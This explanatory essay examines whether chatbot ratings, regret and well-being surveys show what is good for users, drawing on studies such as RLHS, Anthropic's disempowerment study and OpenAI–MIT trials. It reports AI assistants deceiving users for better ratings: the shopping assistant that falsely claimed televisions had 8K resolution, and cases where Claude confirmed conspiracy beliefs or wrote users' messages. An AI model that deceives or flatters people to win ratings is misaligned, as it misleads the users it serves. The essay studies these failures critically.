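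Some researchers had worried about worse effects before the GPT-4o update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) points out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to seriously harm themselves or others happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. A handful of cases can't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour, but the paper's experiments produced similar results.

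### Rating again after the consequences

An obvious remedy is to ask people later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a guess about how the advice will turn out. Much of the information behind that guess comes from the chatbot itself. Training a chatbot on these ratings therefore rewards it for making people optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

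In Liang and colleagues' main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has to ask a shopping chatbot which models have it. The researchers score the result as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature they needed. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 scores 0.8. The researchers trained small language models as shop assistants and had a larger one play the customers. When these customers rated the assistant immediately, its ratings rose during training while their results fell below zero, because the assistant had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

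In *hindsight simulation*, the rater gives a rating only after seeing what happened next. The simulated customer buys the television, and the simulation then reveals whether it has 8K resolution, so no real person has to make a bad purchase. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by lying about the television, because its claims don't affect what the customer receives.

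Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants and asked for a rating before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
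| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The remedy works well here because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and because the researchers told participants what to want. It is much harder to simulate what will happen if someone refuses to apologise to their brother, and harder still to say which outcome should count as success. People also learn in hindsight only how the option they chose turned out. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a customer whom the assistant had talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower their rating.

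A later rating is not always better than an earlier one. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel with a friend, the friendship ends, and a year later they think the friend was never worth keeping. They would then rate the advice highly. They may be correct, or they may have come to terms with a loss, and the rating would be the same either way.

More recent proposals seek better feedback from real users. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgment at the time of use can mislead when the consequences come later, and proposes following people over time and combining their reflections with data about their behaviour. That would avoid errors in the simulation, though the people who keep answering may differ from those who drop out. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes an interface that lets users highlight part of a reply and say what is wrong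 with it. A developer would learn much more from this than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but users would still be commenting before they had tried the advice.

### What a rating is evidence of

A rating is good evidence of how a reply struck the person who rated it. How much more it shows depends on what that person could check. Someone who asked for a shorter email can see whether it is shorter, and a programmer can run the code before rating the reply, but someone who asked whether a lump is dangerous can judge little beyond the reply's tone.

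Han and colleagues make a reasonable case for using users' ratings anyway. Annotators follow guidelines written by a company, which may miss real users' goals and values. Ratings also predict whether people keep using an assistant. Among new users of Meta's assistant, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of thumbs down on the first day went with 7% lower odds of still using it in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds. But this shows only that ratings agree with return visits, and in the GPT-4o test the two agreed but were both misleading.

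The case for relying on a thumbs down is stronger than the case for relying on a thumbs up. Even in its account of what went wrong with GPT-4o, OpenAI held that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users can spot many failures immediately. For example, Meta's characters sometimes answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi, and a user who marks such a reply down is right. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues more generally that developers should favor training on negative constraints over training on positive preferences.

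Negative ratings can also mislead. A chatbot will probably get some thumbs down for rightly refusing a dangerous request or for telling a user that they were at fault in a quarrel. Someone has to read the conversation to find out whether the reply or the user was mistaken, so a thumbs down is more useful for finding failures than as an automatic reward in training.

Using ratings as evidence of what is good for users requires a premise about value. When an answer plainly fails, that premise is easy to accept, since almost everyone agrees that people should get answers in a language they can read. Treating a thumbs up as evidence that advice about a quarrel was good for the user requires a much less plausible premise, that advice is good for someone if it pleases them when they get it. Even a hedonist would reject this, because someone who enjoys being told they were right may miss out on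 many pleasant evenings with a friend as a result.

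## Regret

Someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice usually knows how the advice turned out, which they could not have known when they rated it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers of the dishonest assistant were content until they learned what their new television couldn't do. Regret also draws on the user's own standards. If a company changes its chatbot because users wish they hadn't listened to it, it doesn't have to claim to know better than they do how to live, and people with very different ideas of a good life could accept its reason. Regret therefore looks like better evidence than a rating, provided companies can find out who feels it and people tend to regret what harms them.

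### Surveys and "unregretted" time

The simplest method is to ask people whether they regret the time they spent, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Suppose someone spends an evening talking to a chatbot about a break-up and misses a friend's call. They may regret missing the call and still be glad, on the whole, that they had the conversation. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) explains that "regret" can mean either wishing, all things considered, that one had not done something, or only recognizing that there was something bad about doing it. The person in this example would answer yes to "Do you regret any of last night's conversation?" but no to "Do you wish you hadn't had it?"

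Answers about regret also depend on when people are asked. A person asked at midnight may just be tired, and a month later they have probably forgotten the evening. Anyone who regretted using the app enough to delete it is unlikely to see the survey.

When X was still called Twitter, according to Gizmodo, its owner Elon Musk said he wanted to optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes" and ran a poll asking how people's feeds compared with six months earlier. The poll measured how people rated their feeds, and those who had already left could not answer it. Robison (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* that the usage figure Musk published in January 2024 counted all the seconds people spent on X, regretted or not, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion.

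Musk has also promised to change X's algorithm because too much negativity "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time" (Raw Story, *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*). When the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy complained in June 2026 that X had become more aggressive than ever, Musk replied that the algorithm needed "a complete overhaul", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

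Even an accurate count of unregretted time would be a lenient target, because it treats regretted time as having no value when its value may be negative. If the user in the chatbot session regrets exactly the ten turns they could not resist, the five useful turns still count as unregretted, just as they would without the other ten. But those ten changed a gain of 3 units into a loss of 1. A company that maximised unregretted time would have no reason to remove them, and it would have a reason to add more if one in ten happened to be welcome. A better target would count regretted time against the product.

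### Looking for regret in 1.5 million conversations

Chatbot users sometimes express regret unprompted when they tell the chatbot what happened after they took its advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such statements in 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service for Anthropic's assistant, sampled at random from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

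The paper studies what it calls disempowerment. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when that is not what they believe, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

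An outsider could check whether the forest is scrubland, but the other two cases depend on what this person values. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that a chatbot that substitutes its own values risks disempowering them, even if this is well-intentioned. Apart from factual accuracy, they assess each person against that person's own values and make no perfectionist judgments about which values are best, such as whether forests matter more than jobs.

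Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so the study mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these for the three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, letting a minor factual error pass is mild, and confirming someone's belief in a government plot against them is severe. The model also graded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

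They checked Opus 4.5 against human judgments on 50 conversations, each graded on all seven scales. It chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so unless the human had chosen "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 graded as having moderate or severe potential.

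Severe potential was rare. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, it appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives, colleagues and intelligence services were conspiring against them. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It wrote people's romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users usually asked for this, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and rarely objected to the responses.

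### How users rated these conversations

The researchers then ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher percentage of thumbs up than the sample as a whole.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that disempowerment had occurred, which Sharma and colleagues call *actualised* disempowerment. In this group, the results differed among the three kinds.

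| What the chatbot distorted | Signs that the classifier looked for | Share of the 1.5 million conversations | Ratings compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user firmly adopts a false belief, or acts on one | 0.048% | Above |
| Value judgments | The user adopts a value from the chatbot and later disowns it | None found | Below |
| Actions | The user acts on the chatbot's guidance and then regrets it, resents it or sees that it was not their own judgment | 0.018% | Below |

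The shares come from the random sample, and the ratings come from the sample of rated conversations. People whose actions were distorted had typically sent a partner, a relative or someone they were pursuing a message that Claude wrote or coached them to write. Afterwards they said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who held false beliefs said things like "you've opened my eyes". Most of them kept those beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

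According to Anthropic's summary, users tend to rate disempowering conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them. But the classifier's instructions count an action only if the user acted because of the chatbot and expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action did not reflect their own judgment. Someone who sent Claude's message to an estranged brother and came back delighted does not count, nor does someone who sent a message that badly misrepresented them and never noticed. For value judgments, the instructions likewise require regret, discomfort or disavowal. The poor ratings therefore don't show that people enjoy a disempowering conversation until they act on it and that regret then corrects their first impression, although the summary's wording encourages that reading.

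So the study found that people who complain in words about a chatbot's guidance also tend to give it a thumbs down, not that people who act on the guidance rate it poorly. Sharma and colleagues partly recognise this, since they explain the low ratings by noting that the signs used to identify cases often include regret. But if regret helped to pick out the cases, the low ratings cannot be independent evidence that regret identifies harm.

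It is also unclear how often the classifier for value judgments is right, because the researchers found no genuine examples on which to refine it, though they had a handful for beliefs and actions.

The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because the classifier could identify those cases without any sign of regret. Their value as evidence depends on whether Opus 4.5 correctly judged the beliefs to be false. That is fairly easy when someone believes that a dead person is stalking them, and harder when they believe that an acquaintance secretly loves them. If the judgments were correct, these people were probably worse informed after the conversation than before it, and the company would not have learned this from their ratings or, in most cases, from anything they said.

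All the rating results have limits. A thumbs up applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic notes that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One possible reason is that better models gave people fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. However, the choice of topic alone does not seem to explain the high ratings, because the researchers found the same pattern in every domain.

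A lay summary of *Who's in Charge?* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the ratings as "revealing an important tension between user preferences and long-term human flourishing". The paper's abstract describes them only as "possibly suggesting" a tension with empowerment. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better, because the study measured whether people believe truths and live by their own values, not whether those values are worth living by.

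### Whether training rewards it

Because developers train preference models on human judgments, a chatbot might learn to give people the disempowering replies they seem to like. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would encourage such replies.

The researchers had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could easily be disempowering, for example because the user had just asked what to do. They then had Haiku 4.5, instructed to be disempowering, answer each one ten times, and kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported disempowerment. For instance, if a user asked for a moral verdict, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but a reply that turned the user back to their own values did not.

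Finally, the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best reply from groups of up to 32. The larger the group, the more the outcome depends on the preference model's scores. Suppose that half the replies to a message are disempowering. A model that always scored them below the other replies would pick one only if every reply in the group was disempowering, which happens 1 time in 4 with two replies and 1 time in 32 with five, while a model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would pick one half the time, however large the group.

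The real preference model behaved much more like the second. Choosing from larger groups of replies neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much. So the model did not show the preference for these replies that users' ratings suggest, but it did not filter them out either. The test conversations were artificial, and the researchers chose them for their difficulty. The grading was also noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes judged the same advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best", so the true effect could be smaller than measured.

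### How much a search for regret would miss

In the random sample, about 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs of distorted action and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs of false belief. If no conversation belongs to both groups, distorted actions make up 27% of the 990 cases. If all 270 also belong to the larger group, they make up 37.5% of the 720. A company that looked for harm only among users who regretted what they had done would therefore examine only about that share of the cases this study found. It would find a few more if it included users who regretted a belief, but most users with false beliefs expressed no regret.

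These percentages don't estimate how much harm regret reveals in general. The group of distorted actions leaves out every harmful action that the user never regretted or disowned, which makes regret look like a more sensitive sign of harm than it is. But many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice presumably never go back to tell it, and the study examined each conversation separately, so it could easily miss regret voiced in another conversation a week later. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low for reasons like these.

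The classifier's instructions help explain why it found no distorted value judgments among 1.5 million conversations. If a user adopts a moral view from Claude and feels that it truly represents them, this counts as genuine moral learning. It counts as distortion only if the user later disowns the view. This is a reasonable way to avoid insulting people who have changed their minds, but it means that the data would not show if a chatbot had completely replaced someone's values. Sharma and colleagues compare such cases to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only years afterwards, though some people presumably never realise it.

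### Regretting a good decision

Suppose a company could record every regret that its users ever had. It would still have to decide what each one meant.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a promising small firm. The chatbot lays out the risks fairly, and the user thinks it over and takes the new job. A year later the firm collapses because its largest customer has gone bankrupt, and the user wishes they had stayed. Their regret is reasonable and is good evidence that they are worse off, but it does not show that the advice was bad or that they chose badly given what they could have known.

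The classifier in the Claude study was supposed to exclude informed choices that merely turned out badly. Yet one of the qualifying examples in its instructions is a user whose family is upset because the user said what the chatbot suggested, even though a family can be upset by something that needed saying.

A developer can partly correct for luck by randomly assigning thousands of users to two versions of a chatbot. About the same number of people in each group will have an employer that goes bankrupt, so a clear difference in regret between the groups would be evidence about the chatbots, even though one user's regret would not be.

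Harman raises the possibility that someone could reasonably regret an action that was right and turned out best in every way they should care about. She tries the example of an action that leads to one's own torture, which seems awful enough to regret whatever it achieves. But she doubts that she could reasonably regret the action if the torture were necessary to save her child's life, and she leaves open whether any such cases exist. Real users may regret such actions unreasonably. Someone who took a chatbot's advice to admit a mistake at work might still cringe at the memory, even though the admission saved their job.

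### Being glad of a harmful one

The opposite error, in which a person is harmed but glad of it, is a greater problem for a company because a larger sample does not remove it. Harman imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and also makes them happy with those choices and glad they took it. Nobody would think this gladness is a reason to take the drug. She also imagines an explorer who believes, because of misleading evidence, that an expensive expedition led to an important discovery. The Claude users who thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes to a conspiracy are in much the same position as the explorer. In principle, better information would change their minds.

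Harman's main examples are harder, because the later gladness is reasonable and nobody has been misled. In one, a girl of fourteen decides to have a child. Her life would have gone better if she had waited, and she could have known it. Years later she loves her child and does not wish she had waited, since this child would then never have existed. Harman thinks her preference is entirely reasonable, but that she still should not have conceived at fourteen, because she did not yet have the love for her child that makes the later preference reasonable.

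The example counts against a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you can reasonably predict that you will reasonably prefer it later, when you will be no worse placed to judge. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because we always aim to believe what is true, and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as we come to love different people and become different people ourselves. Harman applies the same reasoning to parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult the baby has become. She accepts that this case is more contentious, because it relies on the claim that parents should prefer to cure deafness.

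In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that affirming the people and projects at the centre of our lives commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist, which may include decisions we still think were wrong. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers experiences that change both what a person understands and what they care about. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, and asks how a person could choose rationally before such a change. Friends who have already become vampires say it is wonderful, but they are now judging with a vampire's tastes. A company that surveys long-term AI users has a similar problem, because using the product may have changed the tastes by which they judge it.

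If a person would have been glad of either of two choices, their lack of regret cannot show which was better for them. For example, a user might have several friends when they first try a companion chatbot. Over two years, the chatbot takes up more of their evenings, the friends drift away, and the user comes to prefer a quiet life. When asked whether they regret any of it, they say that these have been the best years of their life. They might have said the same about joining a choir if they had done that instead.

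Asking users how glad they are would not help us judge whether a product was good for them. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just managing, and who knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other children considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad of it, and if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. Ranking the choices by how glad she would be therefore favours the worse one. A company that compared its products in this way would favour those that create the strongest attachments. Sharma and colleagues found users who kept anniversaries with Claude and maintained "memory files" so that their partner would persist from one conversation to the next. Such a user's gladness would mostly reflect the attachment, and would be little evidence of whether forming it was good for them.

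None of this shows that the user with the companion chatbot is worse off. The same reasoning would discount the testimony of people who are glad they married. It removes the user's testimony as evidence but doesn't settle whether the chatbot was good for them.

### Regret as fallible evidence

Harman thinks that how people will feel later can still be evidence about what they should do. When she is deciding between working on a paper and going to a movie, she predicts that she'll be glad if she works, and she thinks this is a good reason to work. Things will go better if she works, which explains both why she should and why she'll be glad she did. Since this is usually so, later gladness is a reason to think that a choice was right unless something defeats that reason. She lists four things that would defeat it: the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love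 or attachment, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

A defender of regret data can similarly argue that people mostly regret things because they went badly or didn't fit what the person cares about, so a regret is a reason to suspect that something went wrong. The defender can add that the known exceptions don't make this reason worthless, and that a company can at least check for them.

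This defence works best for small choices that people make often. Someone who regrets most of their late-night sessions with a chatbot has seen dozens of them turn out the same way, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. One more session won't change their values much either, so they regret it in the morning by much the same standards they held the night before. They can also act on the regret. Most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits on their own social media use and kept them, which suggests that at least some people who say they wish they used these apps less mean it.

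For larger choices, a company would have to ask what the person regrets. "It wasn't me" is better evidence against a chatbot than "it backfired", because bad luck can't explain why a message didn't sound like its sender. "You made me do stupid things", another remark that the study reports, is harder to assess. People don't usually admit to something embarrassing without cause, but the speaker may also find it more comfortable to blame the chatbot than themselves. It would help to record what users want before they take the advice. The company would then know whether their aims had changed by the time of the survey, though not whether any change was for the better.

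A company that makes these checks can act on regret without a theory of the good life. If many people say that the messages they sent did not sound like them, the chatbot could ask what they want to say before it drafts anything. The company needs only the premise that it matters what people would want once they know how things turned out. (Whether that amounts to an account of what is good for them is a question about reflective endorsement, which belongs with the theories of well-being.)

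A lack of regret is much weaker evidence, because users who benefited express none, but neither do those who still believe something false, those whose values have changed, or those who left without saying anything. It is least informative in conversations about relationships, where the Claude study found the most disempowerment potential. People rarely decide whether to leave a partner or cut off a parent, and they cannot easily reverse the decision. It can also change whom they love and what they care about, so when they are later asked whether they regret it, they may be judging it by attachments and values that it shaped.

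## Studies of emotional use: logs, surveys and trials

Someone who has gradually come to spend evenings with a chatbot instead of friends may not regret it, but a questionnaire could still record that they are lonelier than they were a year ago. They can answer it without judging the chatbot or even noticing that it has affected them. Researchers have used such questionnaires, along with chat logs, to study affective use, the use of chatbots for emotional purposes. The main difficulty is establishing causation, since the people who seek out chatbots may already be lonely.

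### Counting emotional conversations

The simplest studies only count how many conversations involve emotional use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) starts from about 4.5 million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic excluded requests to write things such as stories or blog posts, then used an automated tool to find conversations in which people turned to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

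The 2.9% figure is only a rough measure of how much people rely on Claude for comfort. The coaching category includes job-search strategy, and some of the counselling conversations came from mental health professionals drafting clinical documents. The figure also leaves out anyone who asks Claude for a story in which a friend consoles them.

Anthropic's figure is also a share of conversations, and Anthropic did not analyse individual users. The same share could come from many people having a few such conversations a year or from a few people having hundreds. Surveys give much higher figures. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults about their use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past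 year, and 8% did so weekly.

Anthropic also measured whether users' messages became more positive over a conversation. It rated their sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1) and compared the user's first three messages with their last three. It excluded conversations with fewer than six user messages. On average, conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice ended slightly more positively than they began.

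A shift toward more positive wording during a conversation is weak evidence that users felt better, and weaker evidence that they were better off. Suppose a user opens with "My boss humiliated me in front of everyone" and finishes with "Thanks, I'll try that." Their wording has become much more positive, though they may feel as bad as before. People tend to describe a problem before discussing what to do about it, and Anthropic acknowledges that this alone could produce the shift. Users who do feel better may still have received bad advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the chatbot that took their side, and it left them less willing to apologise.

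Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring", though it does not claim that the shift lasts. That seems fair for a typical conversation. But a small group's messages could have grown darker without this showing in the average, and the study did not examine extreme usage or the reinforcement of delusions, where spirals would be most likely.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI looked for signs that users were attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of possibly heightened attachment. Among a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

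Such low rates are hard to measure. Suppose 10 users in 10,000 are really attached, and a classifier catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 10 people. It would report 19 attached users in 10,000, more than half of them wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 2 in 1,000, it would report 29. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 made responses that fall short of its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less common. That figure describes how ChatGPT answers people who seem attached to it, and OpenAI gives no figure for whether those people became less attached.

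### Joining logs to surveys

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, came closer to studying individuals. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. From late 2024 they built a group of "power users" by adding anyone who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day, and they compared this group with a random sample of the feature's users. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for 25 kinds of emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name.

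For each classifier, the researchers ranked the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly in English by how often their conversations triggered it. For most classifiers, the majority of users rarely or never triggered the classifier, while the top tenth triggered it regularly and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a "disproportionate share" of affective use, which is weaker than claiming that they account for most of it. Because each classifier had its own ranking, the people who most often expressed affection may not be the ones who most often sought support.

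If emotional use is this concentrated, a harm that affects only the heaviest emotional users might not show up in an average across all users. A company would have to study that group separately to find it.

In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups, including 1,743 power users, answered a short pop-up survey. The groups gave similar answers. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so. Power users were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Respondents may not be typical of voice users, because the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website and the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

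The researchers compared survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are supposed to, but not that the friendship is good or bad for anyone.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. For most, the rate of emotional cues stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives caused the rise.

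Their results on voice show that logs can be misleading about causes. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. They infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which a company with only the logs might mistake for an effect of voice itself.

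### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomized trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues. They recruited 2,539 people in the United States and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked). A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for, and an impersonal one might ask how historical events shaped modern technology. The final sample was 981 people.

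Participants filled in four well-being scales. These measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it and distress at being separated from it), and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life).

On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.02 for each change. Even if this is a change per week, the total over the month is only 0.08 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation on either scale.

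People who used ChatGPT for longer each day scored worse on all four scales. The table shows the difference in final scores between people whose daily use differed by one standard deviation, after adjusting for their initial scores.

| Scale | Range | Average at first measurement | Difference with longer use | Difference in standard deviations of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 | 0.04 |
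| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 | 0.11 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. The loneliness score is an average of eight answers, so changing one answer by one step moves a person's score by 0.125, about four times the difference in the table. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total use, the heaviest users showed larger changes, with significant falls in socialising and significant rises in dependence. Even these people used ChatGPT much less than someone who talks to it for hours a day. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with it, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

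### Why longer use may not be the cause

The researchers set a five-minute minimum but did not otherwise assign how long people used ChatGPT. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps account for existing loneliness but not for changes during the trial. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may then talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends.

People's social lives may have affected how much they used ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Those who used it more also tended to lose social contact over the month (−0.22). The second correlation is stronger, but changes in people's lives that affected both their use and their social contact could still partly explain it.

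Participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise slightly more by the end. This does not show that the chatbot helps isolated people. People with unusually low scores tend to score closer to the average when they answer again, whether or not anything has helped them, because some of them were having a bad week the first time.

Adjusting for time also complicates the results on voice, even though the researchers assigned voice at random, because the voices changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. At equal daily use, people with the neutral and engaging voices ended 0.04 and 0.03 points less lonely, respectively, than people who typed. Their dependence was lower by 0.07 and 0.11, respectively.

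Suppose the engaging voice is so pleasant that nearly everyone talks to it for six minutes, whereas only people who badly want company type for six minutes. A comparison of six-minute users would then set ordinary people in the voice group against lonelier people in the text group, so the voice would seem beneficial even if it had done nothing. Adjusting for loneliness at the start reduces this problem, but people differ in other ways too. Comparing people with equal usage also hides any harm the voice does by keeping people talking. To find the voice's whole effect, a researcher would compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to text, however long they spent.

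### Other limits of the trial

Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, because they wanted people to have used the chatbot before answering. Any attachment formed in the first few days is part of the baseline, so an effect that appeared quickly could be largely missing from the results.

The final sample includes only 39% of the people recruited. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others who missed three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, returned surveys late or used the wrong mode. This happened after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be alike. For example, if the people who found the neutral voice most tedious stopped talking to it, those who remained in that group would be unusually keen on chatbots.

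The trial's most serious weakness is that everyone in it used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it. The fall in loneliness might have come from the holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues point out, and so might the fall in socialising. The trial therefore can't show that ChatGPT relieved loneliness or kept people from their friends. It also used an older model, the version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update that made it more flattering.

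### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues ran a trial that avoids some of these problems. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The trial tested whether a chatbot that tries to build a relationship leads people to want it more without liking it more. Psychologists who study addiction separate wanting from liking because people sometimes keep seeking an experience that they enjoy less and less.

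The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth precisely with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers they added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, as it wrote. Adding more of the vector made the model more likely to joke, claim feelings of its own and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model colder. Participants could not talk the model out of its manner as easily as they might if it were following a written instruction. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

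After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Moderate warmth was the most popular, and the warmest version put people off. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot after a month.

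The results for wanting were different. People with a warm version of the chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold version, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. At the end of the month, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. Yet they felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. It may not be a sign of dependence, since people are often sad when a course or a holiday ends without being dependent on it. Participants could also take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but those with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones.

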